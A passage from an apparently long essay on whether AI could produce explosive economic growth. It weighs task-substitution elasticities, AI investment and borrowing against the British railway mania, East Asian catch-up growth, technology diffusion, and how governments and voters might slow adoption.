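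Part of this dispute is about what should count as growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will take over whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and that the others don't matter for growth. Robots could multiply mines, factories and power stations without kindergarten teachers. But gross domestic product counts whatever people pay for. If people still wanted human teachers and nurses while manufactured goods became almost free, those services would take up a growing share of their spending, and measured growth would slow even as physical production soared.

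### How strongly tasks limit each other

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where an economy run entirely by machines can always build more of them, but it is less clear for a real economy. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the later weak links, and if energy supply grew slowly, a low elasticity would hold back an economy of robots just as it holds back one with a shortage of electricians. Energy supply is easier to expand than human labour, though, because robots can build power stations.

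Some writers on AI think the elasticity is much higher than 0.3. Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that remote work might easily replace in-person work, in which case a large increase in the number of remote AI workers would raise total output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* divides the economy into two kinds of firms that use different mixtures of remote and in-person work. The economy-wide elasticity is then an average of several narrower elasticities, and it changes as remote work becomes more plentiful. It can start high and later fall below 1, and the rapid growth then fades. An elasticity measured when AI did little of the work could therefore be a poor guide to an economy in which AI did most of it.

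Past estimates may also understate how easily general-purpose AI could replace workers, because they describe how firms replaced workers with machines that could each do only one thing. Nobody has estimated σ for tasks using data from a period of general-purpose AI, yet in Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough to turn steady growth into explosive growth.

Economists seem to disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) broke down the differences between experts' forecasts and found that most of the disagreement came from the first question. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when human-level robots will arrive.

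### The size of the AI sector now

AI companies are still very small compared with the world economy. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, up from about $6 billion in 2024. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so OpenAI's revenue was less than 0.02 percent of the total. Even if every dollar of the increase had been new output, it would have added only about a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth. Another tripling in 2026 would bring revenue to about $60 billion, or 0.05 percent of world output.

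The size of the AI sector depends on what one includes. Adding up the sales of AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers counts some money several times, because developers pay cloud providers, who in turn buy the chips. Suppose that, without this double counting, the sector contributes $200 billion, or about 0.17 percent of world output. If it doubled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, it would reach 1 percent of output in less than three years and half of output in nine or ten. If it instead grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 27 years to reach half.

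Those dates assume that AI's output adds to the rest of the economy's output, and weak links would make them much later. But AI's revenue is some evidence about weak links. If AI were confined to a fixed set of tasks and σ were below 1, its share of spending should fall as it became cheaper and more plentiful, as the share paid to computers did. OpenAI's revenue has instead grown far faster than the economy. The most likely explanation is that AI is spreading to new tasks faster than falling prices reduce what customers pay for the old ones. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest that most growth comes from this kind of spread. But a few years of rising sales can't show how far AI will spread. Spending on computers also rose for a while in the 1990s before their share of income fell.

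Revenue can also understate AI's effect, because customers buy AI only if they expect it to be worth more than it costs. If users gained five dollars for every dollar they paid, $60 billion of revenue would correspond to gains of about 0.25 percent of world output. An earlier version of Imas's review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, found that studies of individual workers and firms showed benefits from AI that were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American figures, Imas saw signs of such gains there too, but cautioned that the evidence was not final.

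## What faster growth from a modern baseline has looked like

Britain's income per person was rising by only about 0.3 percent a year before its growth accelerated. Other countries have since accelerated from higher rates, and in some of them growth increased by far more than it did in Britain. But the United States, the leading economy of the past century, has grown at a mostly steady rate, which is a strong reason to doubt that AI will change that rate.

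### Two percent a year since 1870

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, making Americans nearly twenty times as rich. It departed from this trend during the Great Depression and the rebound during and after the Second World War, but then returned to roughly its earlier path. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. Engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed. Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, concludes that apparently none of these inventions changed the long-run growth rate.

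Denmark's growth has been just as steady. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) notes that Danish income in 2010 could have been predicted to within about 1 percent from just its 1910 level and the growth rate in that period, 1.9 percent a year. The paper adds that this argument is somewhat circular, because the countries we now call leading are the ones that kept growing. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but later fell behind.

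The rate is also less steady over shorter periods. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year after that. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* argues that earlier general purpose technologies sped up productivity growth. Both claims are compatible with the 150-year average, because a decade of growth at 3 percent instead of 2 leaves people about 10 percent richer but adds less than 0.1 percentage points to that average. The long record is therefore much stronger evidence against a lasting rise in growth than against a faster decade or two.

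### Did new technology keep growth from falling?

Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* allow two readings of this record. One is that major technologies do not raise the growth rate, and AI probably won't either. The other is that ideas were becoming harder to find, and growth would have slowed without new technologies to offset this. Jones (2025) compares the second case to the Red Queen's race, in which "we have to run faster and faster to stay in the same place".

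Growth figures cannot distinguish between the two readings, since both imply 2 percent, but research spending is more informative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income growing at a constant rate. If research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, and the country had stopped increasing its effort when growth was 2 percent, growth would have fallen to about 1.2 percent after 13 years and 0.2 percent after 150. Jones and Tonetti's finding that most productivity growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over new tasks also supports the second reading.

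The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If a productivity index rises by 2 points a year, growth is 2 percent when the index is at 100 but only 1 percent when it reaches 200. If a new technology then doubles the yearly gain to 4 points, growth returns to 2 percent. Philippon finds only one such increase in the yearly gain in 130 years of American productivity, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale.

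On the second reading, steady growth in research effort is enough to keep productivity growth steady even as research gets harder, as in the models of the loop between population and ideas. Inventions don't have to arrive, by coincidence, just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This reading is also more favourable to an acceleration than it first appears, because AI that made research effort grow much faster could raise the rate of productivity growth.

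Baily and Kane (2026) think generative AI may be unusual because it is both a general purpose technology and an invention that improves research. They expect such technologies to have lasting effects on growth, whereas the effects of most innovations fade once everyone who wants the innovation has it. But Jones notes that many earlier general purpose technologies also made research more productive, for instance through better scientific instruments. To be unusual in this way, AI would have to do more of the research than those instruments did.

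### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Countries behind the frontier have accelerated much more. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched data on 110 countries for such cases. They counted an acceleration when output per person grew by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years, and at least 2 percentage points faster than in the eight years before. To exclude recoveries, they also required output at the end to be higher than in any year before the acceleration. The table shows some of their cases.

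| Country and starting year | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1958 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 3.2 |
| South Korea, 1962 | 0.6% | 6.9% | 6.3 |
| South Korea, 1984 | 4.4% | 8.0% | 3.7 |
| China, 1978 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.1 |
| China, 1990 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.8 |
| United States, 1961 | 0.9% | 3.9% | 3.0 |

At 9 percent a year, income per person doubles in eight years, compared with 35 years at the American rate. Growth was even faster in the best single years, when total output in the national accounts rose by about 13 percent in Japan and about 15 percent in South Korea and China. The definition also includes good stretches that follow bad ones, as in the United States, where growth soon returned to its usual average.

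China's first jump in growth may have been smaller than the table suggests. Pritchett and Summers, who use newer data and different periods, put its growth at 4.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1977, 7.6 percent from 1977 to 1991 and 8.6 percent from 1991 to 2010. On these figures, growth rose in two steps and took more than a decade to reach its highest average. Incomes grew roughly fourteenfold in the 33 years from 1977 to 2010. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would achieve the same increase in ten years.

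Investment reached well over a third of output in Japan around 1970 and in South Korea around 1990, and more than 45 percent in China around 2011. The usual share in the United States is about a fifth.

Output per person rarely grows by more than 6 percent a year for long. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes of such growth, with a median length of nine years, although their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight. South Korea kept it up for 29 years, Taiwan for 32 and China for at least 33. Only two episodes ended because growth rose further, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Growth typically fell back to about 2 percent, close to the world average.

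Pritchett and Summers concluded in 2014 that China's growth would probably slow sharply. They estimated that if China followed the same pattern as other countries, its output per person would grow by roughly 3 to 5 percent a year over the next decade. China did slow, but its total output still grew by 5 percent in 2025 while its population was shrinking. Growth rates tend strongly to return to the average, but there are important exceptions.

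### How common accelerations are and what comes before them

Hausmann and colleagues found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992. Sixty of the 110 countries studied had at least one, and a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, which left output almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

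Sixty-nine of the accelerations could be tracked long enough to see what happened next. In 37 of them, growth stayed above 2 percent a year for roughly another decade. In 16 it was positive but slower, and in the other 16 income fell.

The accelerations most relevant to AI are the 22 of these 69 that began in countries already growing by at least 2 percent a year. Twelve of the 22 lasted, about the same proportion as among the rest. But their gains were smaller than the others', averaging about 3.6 percentage points across the 21 cases with listed growth rates. The largest was in Botswana, where diamonds helped raise growth from 2.9 to 11.7 percent a year. Even that fourfold increase was well short of the tenfold increase that explosive growth would require.

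Accelerations were very hard to predict. The ratio of investment to output typically rose by 16 percent when an acceleration began (from 20 to about 23 percent, for example), exports rose too, and the currency lost value. Yet fewer than one in five economic liberalizations led to an acceleration, and 85 percent of accelerations began without a liberalization. In the years when an acceleration did start, Hausmann and colleagues' statistical model gave it an average probability of only about 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for all years. They suspect that the causes were mostly local and often small.

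Hausmann and colleagues found one apparently strong predictor of growth accelerations, a change of political regime, which came before or during about half of all accelerations. *Growth Accelerations and Regime Changes* (Jong-A-Pin and de Haan, 2008) traced this result to an error in the manual for the political data, which had led Hausmann and colleagues to count very small political changes as regime changes. In the corrected data, the share is 22 percent, and regime changes do not reliably predict accelerations.

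The list of accelerations also has problems. *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* (Xu 2011) repeated the search with two newer sets of output figures and could confirm only 45 of the 83, even after allowing the starting dates to differ by two years. Haiti has the largest acceleration on the original list, with growth of 12.7 percent a year from 1990, but its income fell over the same period in both newer datasets. Xu also found no robust link between accelerations and rising investment. Even so, accelerations of several percentage points happen fairly often in poorer countries, though economists cannot predict where.

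### The American war economy

Rich countries can also grow very quickly in an emergency. In the official US accounts, total output grew by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942, 17 percent in 1943 and 8 percent in 1944. Military spending rose from about 2 percent of output in 1940 to about 40 percent in 1944. Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944.

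The war economy of 1940 to 1944 is the closest a leading economy has come to explosive growth, but it still fell well short. Output rose by more than 75 percent in those years but did not double in any four-year period, so it would not have met even Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

Much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Nearly 15 percent of the workforce was unemployed in 1940 and just over 1 percent in 1944. An economy with full employment, like the American one today, has no such reserve, although AI systems could provide a new one. The economic historian Robert Higgs doubts the output figures because ordinary markets did not set the prices the government paid for weapons. The economic historian Alexander Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war because firms had to switch abruptly to products they had little experience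 making. Output fell when the government stopped buying weapons, and in 1947 it was about 13 percent below its 1944 level.

The war does show that existing firms can reorganize within two or three years when one buyer will pay for almost anything they produce. Companies adopting AI have to find customers and make a profit, so they will probably take longer to reorganize.

### Copying technology and inventing it

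Japan, South Korea and China could buy machines that engineers elsewhere had designed and tested, and they could see which industries had made other countries rich. A country at the frontier has to develop the technology first, so catch-up growth is weak evidence of how fast AI itself will improve.

East Asia's growth is more informative about what happens after a company has developed an AI system that can do a job. Every other firm is then in a position somewhat like South Korea's in 1962, because the technology exists and the task is to put it to use. East Asia shows that societies can adopt new methods fast enough to raise income by 7 to 9 percent a year for decades. If AI eventually made rich countries four times as productive, and they absorbed the gains at 7 percent a year, fast growth would last about twenty years and then fade. The Foundation for American Innovation expects a similar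 path, with a temporary and possibly dramatic speed-up. It doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent, a rate that even catch-up economies have never sustained.

The investment figures suggest why not. To keep capital growing as fast as output, an economy must invest

investment share = (capital / yearly output) × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

If capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, growth of 10 percent requires an investment share of 45 percent, about the share China reached. Growth of 30 percent would require 105 percent, more than the economy produces. An economy with China's investment share could grow at 30 percent only if its capital were worth no more than about 1.3 years of output, so each dollar of capital would have to produce more than twice as much. Machines that worked without people might make capital that productive, but no catch-up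 economy had them. The main limit on East Asian growth may therefore not apply to a fully automated economy, though it would apply to one that used AI mainly to assist workers.

### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about how much these precedents prove. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu co-wrote the paper on explosive growth from automation. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade, or about 20 percent a year per person. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu initially put the probability of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. They agreed to talk again once income per person has tripled, which would take six years at 20 percent growth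 and 55 years at 2 percent.

Besiroglu uses East Asia's double-digit growth to argue that very fast growth is not strange enough to dismiss from the start. Clancy accepts this, but replies that a sudden increase in available intelligence did not cause any of the earlier accelerations. Besiroglu thinks electricity and computers left growth at 2 percent because they could not fully replace workers.

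Clancy replies with a simple model in which inventing requires a great many tasks. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks people still do, and those people move to the remaining ones. Research also gets harder, so each task takes 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent even as machines do more of the work. Growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task. If machines took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year and research got harder at the same rate, growth would double in about 17 years.

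Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely needs faster or complete automation, and expects AI to bring it. Engineers used to automate one part of production at a time, and firms had to reorganize around each new machine. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies can improve it partly by buying more computing power. Besiroglu estimates that AI able to do three quarters of all tasks could raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold.

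That estimate is high if tasks are as hard to substitute for each other as Jones and Tonetti assume. Their formula gives a gain of about sevenfold, even if all the displaced workers and equipment are fully productive in the remaining tasks. A sevenfold gain would still mean growth of more than 20 percent a year if it took ten years, which is explosive by the debaters' definition, but only about 4 percent a year if it took fifty.

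Clancy expects something nearer to the slower case because of "a billion little bottlenecks", small delays in different industries that could together stop explosive growth even if no single one does. Crops need time to grow, and new drugs need trials. An AI system may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice because nobody has recorded the data it would need. Licensing rules protect many professions, and rival advertisers or political parties might use AI mostly to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations, and that governments would find it hard to resist such large gains. Clancy regards these answers as speculative.

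The historical cases give both Clancy and Besiroglu some support. The war economy and East Asia show that firms and workers can change much faster than they usually have reason to, which weakens the argument from delays. But as Clancy points out, firms already had good reasons to automate in the twentieth century, and growth did not rise. Besiroglu's argument therefore depends on AI being different from earlier automation, and catch-up growth cannot show that it is. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75 percent a reasonable probability.

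## Capital, trade and states already in place

Britain in the 1760s had few factories, slow roads and a government that had never counted its population. AI companies in 2026 can borrow on world capital markets, buy chips from Taiwan and ask officials for land and permits. Inheriting a developed economy also has drawbacks, because these companies depend on lenders, suppliers and voters who can delay them.

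### Investment then and now

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow argued that an economy takes off when investment rises from about 5 percent of output to 10 percent or more within about two decades. The British record does not fit this well. *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870* (Broadberry and de Pleijt, 2021) cites estimates by Charles Feinstein that put domestic investment at 8 percent of output in the 1760s, 13 percent in the 1790s and 10 percent in the 1850s. The early shares are much lower with Crafts's slower-growing estimates of output. On Broadberry and de Pleijt's own estimates, the share rose gradually and barely reached 10 percent by the 1860s, or 14 percent including overseas investment.

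The world now invests about a quarter of its output, roughly three times the British share in the 1760s. A model by Erdil and Besiroglu makes it possible to estimate what this difference is worth. Technology in the model stays the same, and the economy grows only by building more machines and more AI workers. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If it invests a quarter of its output, the threshold is about $20,700 per AI worker. At 8 percent, the threshold is only about $4,100. An economy that invested as little as Britain did would have to wait until AI workers became five times cheaper. That would take about six years if the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Six years is a modest head start compared with the century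 or so that British industrialization took.

The calculation is rough. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as that estimate, explosive growth looks unlikely at the computing prices they used. They also leave out the cost of robots and assume that equipment hardly wears out. If 30 percent of equipment wore out each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of its output, a share few countries have ever reached, instead of 20 percent.

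A large capital stock also needs a lot of upkeep. If capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, replacing it takes 15 percent of output, nearly twice what Britain invested in total in the 1760s. Only the remaining investment, a tenth of output, adds to the stock. But a company replacing a worn-out machine can choose a different kind, so replacement spending also helps new technology spread.

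### Railways and data centres

Britain paid for one very large new technology, the railways, with a low overall rate of investment. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, describes the Railway Mania of the 1840s, when investors put about £44 million into railways in the peak year of 1847. This was at least 7 percent of output, a share equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the United States when he wrote, and more than twice what Britain spent on its military. By Odlyzko's count, the labourers building the lines outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

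AI investment is larger in dollars but smaller relative to the economy. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025 and $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of American output and about 14 percent of American private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. It overstates the five companies' AI investment in the United States because it includes spending abroad and on things like warehouses. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only AI data centres and their equipment within the country, and finds that they made up about 0.8 percent of output in the first quarter of 2026. This share is also approximate, because Epoch AI, which published the estimate,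 attributes all growth in computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend to AI.

| Investment | Share of output |
|---|---|
| All domestic investment, Britain, 1760s | 8% or less |
| All domestic investment, Britain, 1860s | about 10% |
| British railways, 1847 | at least 7% |
| All investment, world, today | about 25% |
| US telecommunications, late-1990s peak | about 1.5% |
| Five large technology companies, 2026 (worldwide spending as a share of US output) | 2.4% |
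| AI data centres in the United States, early 2026 | about 0.8% |

If Americans devoted as large a share of output to AI as the British did to railways in 1847, they would spend about $2.2 trillion a year. The railways took up most of what Britain normally invested, while AI takes up at most a seventh of American private investment. AI spending could therefore grow several times over before it reached the share that Britain, a much poorer economy, briefly spent on railways. In *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, Odlyzko (2024) puts the total cost of the 1840s mania at 15 to 20 percent of a year's output. He had earlier compared it to $4 trillion for the United States, which implies nearly 30 percent.

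### Borrowing for AI

Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, together plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital than their operations brought in.

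The companies have turned to borrowing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips. A fall in demand for AI would then reduce both the chip maker's sales and the value of its investment.

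The same report finds that AI investment has supported world growth, but may also be pushing up real interest rates. If so, other companies pay more to borrow and some invest less, which means part of the AI investment replaces other investment instead of adding to it.

Victorian financing was no safer. In the 1860s, railway builders hid growing debts behind new kinds of securities and obscure accounts, until the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866. Odlyzko finds that short-term interest rates had risen high enough to damage ordinary businesses without stopping the boom. Investors in the earlier mania had hoped for dividends of 10 percent, but railway shares paid an average of 1.83 percent in 1850.

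Even so, railway construction continued after the excitement ended. Parliament authorized 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850, but companies still invested more in 1850 than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much that completing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. Shareholders bore the losses, but the lines remained, and by 1870 Britain had about 15,000 miles of railway, three quarters of the network's peak length around 1914.

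A crash in AI investment would probably leave less behind than a crash in railway investment. Historians of British capital assume that railway track and embankments lasted a hundred years, whereas AI chips can become obsolete within about five. Buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer. If AI were already useful and cheap to run before a crash, people would keep using it, but a crash could set it back much further if it still needed years of expensive research.

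Wachter and Wachter draw a more optimistic conclusion from the spending. In their model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so a sudden rise in productivity leaves it with far too little equipment and it invests heavily to catch up. They expect the five companies to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, and calculate that productivity in AI must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify that investment. That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to the growth of total output by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could add up to 58 points.

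The calculation assumes that the companies are right about their future profits. Railway investors also bet enormous sums on a technology that transformed the economy, and most lost money. Investment on this scale is good evidence that well-informed people expect AI to be very productive, but weaker evidence that it will be, or will be soon.

### Old equipment, new technology

Existing buildings, roads and power lines can save a lot of time. In 2024 xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. In the 1840s, by contrast, work on a railway usually began about a year after Parliament approved it and took several more years to finish. Existing capital helps AI software even more, because billions of people already own the phones and computers they need to use it.

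New capacity can still arrive late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Yet Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late. An electricity grid designed for slowly rising demand may also take years to expand, even though connecting to it is quicker than building a new one.

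Firms that already own old equipment may also be slower to adopt something better. Suppose a new machine makes a product for $70, of which $30 is running costs and $40 pays for the machine. An old kind of machine makes it for $90, of which $60 is running costs and $30 pays for the machine. A new firm would choose the new machine, but a firm that already owned the old one would keep it, because it has already paid for the machine and now spends only the $60 in running costs. If the total cost of the new technology fell by 5 percent a year, the established firm would switch after about three years, when that cost reached about $60.

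This kind of delay lasted much longer in American factories. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, and about half by 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The greatest gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and factories could arrange machines in the order of production.

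An economy with almost no modern factories does not face this delay. But Britain in 1760 had water wheels, workshops and horses that people had already paid for, and some water mills kept competing with steam for much of the nineteenth century. The main difference today is that there is much more existing capital. AI fits fairly easily into jobs that people already do on computers, because it can use the same files and programs. In factories and hospitals and on building sites, companies may have to replace equipment or redesign the work around AI.

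### Trade, diffusion and dependence

Exports were less than a tenth of world output before 1870 and are more than a quarter today, so the maker of a useful new product can find customers in many countries almost at once. New technologies also reach countries sooner than they used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steamships, about half a century for electricity and roughly fifteen years for personal computers.

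AI has spread even faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. The adoption lag for AI chatbots has been close to zero in much of the world by Comin and Hobijn's measure, which records when a technology arrives in a country.

But a technology can arrive long before people use it much. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used technologies had widened. Asking a chatbot for advice once a week counts as use, but it changes the economy far less than reorganizing a company around AI. The user figures show that many people already have access to AI, but not how long more intensive use will take.

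Trade also lets production concentrate in a few places. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt AI investment everywhere. Industrial Britain was similarly vulnerable. Before the American Civil War, its mills bought around three quarters of their cotton from the United States, and when the war cut off supplies, many closed or went onto short hours. Britain found more cotton in India and Egypt within a few years, but a country would probably need longer to build an advanced chip industry.

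Even without a disaster, a small group of suppliers can limit how much real investment a given amount of money buys. Spending by the five companies that Wachter and Wachter follow almost doubled between 2025 and 2026. If suppliers could increase production by only 30 percent in a year, doubling spending would raise prices by about half. The investment figures would then greatly overstate the pace of physical expansion.

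### Crawford on slow transitions

In *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that even the most important technologies take a long time to transform an economy. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. An observer could have guessed that engines would one day power factories and replace horses, but they took more than fifty years to come into wide use in factories and about a century to power boats and locomotives. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses.

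Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth using far from a mine, and their back-and-forth motion suited pumps better than rotating machinery. They were also too heavy for vehicles. Inventors had to solve each problem separately, and other people had to develop the machines and business methods that would use the engines. Crawford expects AI to go through a similar process, faster than steam did but still over decades.

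The forecast depends heavily on when one starts counting, and history does not determine the right starting point. According to Kishtainy, steam raised British productivity only after 1830, about 118 years after Newcomen's engine. If AI took as long, counting from the first AI programs of the mid-1950s, it would reach the same point in the 2070s. If it moved ten times as fast as steam and the count began in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer design used in today's language models, it would get there around 2029.

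A transition can also be slow on average but include very fast years. Industrialization was made up of many separate changes that each started slowly, sped up and levelled off, and growth was many times faster in some decades than in others. Even if Crawford is right that AI's transition will take decades, we may already be some way into it, and the fastest part need not come at the end. Some of Crawford's critics go further and multiply the fastest growth of the industrial era by ten, so that the economy doubles in about a year. They are extrapolating by ratio, as Hanson's forecast does, and the fastest industrial growth came from countries that were copying technology.

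A stronger reply is that some causes of delay have weakened. Eighteenth-century engineers had few precise tools, and news of better designs travelled slowly. AI companies can send an improved model to all their customers in a day, and AI may help design the complementary inventions that once took decades. This reply works best for software. New drugs still need trials and new power stations still need building, so Crawford's argument still largely applies there, though perhaps over a shorter period.

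### What governments could do in 1800 and can do now

Britain's government was effective for its time, but it was small. Taxes took roughly a tenth of national income in the mid-eighteenth century. Britain had no income tax until 1799, no national census until 1801 and no professional police force in London until 1829. In 1847, the national budget was about £50 million, not much more than private investors spent on railways that year. Taxes in the average rich country now take about a third of output, and officials there routinely inspect workplaces, license professions and plan electricity grids.

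Odlyzko's comparisons with the United States also show how much larger government has become. The railway spending of 1847 was equivalent to over $1 trillion in the modern US economy when measured against output, but over $3 trillion when measured against government spending, because government now makes up about three times as large a share of the economy. A large state has more money to support a technology and more ways to obstruct it.

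Britain's state was small, but it could still help a new industry. Unlike other governments, it left the cost of building railways almost entirely to private investors, but Parliament let railway companies force landowners to sell. This was controversial in a Parliament of landowners, who insisted on long hearings first. Governments today can also force land sales, and they can subsidize new industries as well. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories, and in July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer them federal land.

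The Bank of England notes that government debt is still rising relative to output around the world, which leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. A state that collects a third of national income may therefore have less money to spare than its size suggests, particularly if an AI-related financial crisis reduced its tax revenue.

### Resistance in the mills and at the ballot box

Workers in industrializing Britain had few legal ways to stop employers from introducing machines. From 1811 the Luddites, mostly textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, broke machines that they blamed for low wages and lost work. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death. Factories continued to spread. Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern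 England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

Today, people who object to AI can vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry. Capital B, a news organization, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

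Such votes can delay projects and raise costs, but a company refused permission in one county may find another that wants the tax revenue. The votes would matter much more if every suitable place voted the same way. The Luddites faced a state that sided with factory owners, and few of them could vote. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, they could elect governments that restricted it. In this respect a modern state may be a greater obstacle to a new technology than the British state was, because it answers to more of the people the technology affects.

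### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict AI without banning it by limiting the computing power companies may use to train a system, applying copyright law strictly to training data, or requiring people to supervise some work, for instance in courts and hospitals. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than most rules about software because training needs large, visible data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that a frightening accident could persuade governments to act.

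They nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, mainly because governments have so much to gain from AI. A country that held back could fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power, so each has a reason to go ahead even if all would prefer to slow down. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which have continued to spread despite international agreements, than nuclear power, which many countries have restricted heavily. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, observe that the belief that AI will transform society itself creates pressure to develop it first. Rivalry can therefore speed up AI even if the belief is wrong.

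Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. In computer vision, researchers estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. After ten years at those rates, a developer could reach the same performance with 1/180 to 1/10,000 of the original computing. A government would have to keep tightening the limit and monitoring smaller and smaller users, and other governments would have to do the same.

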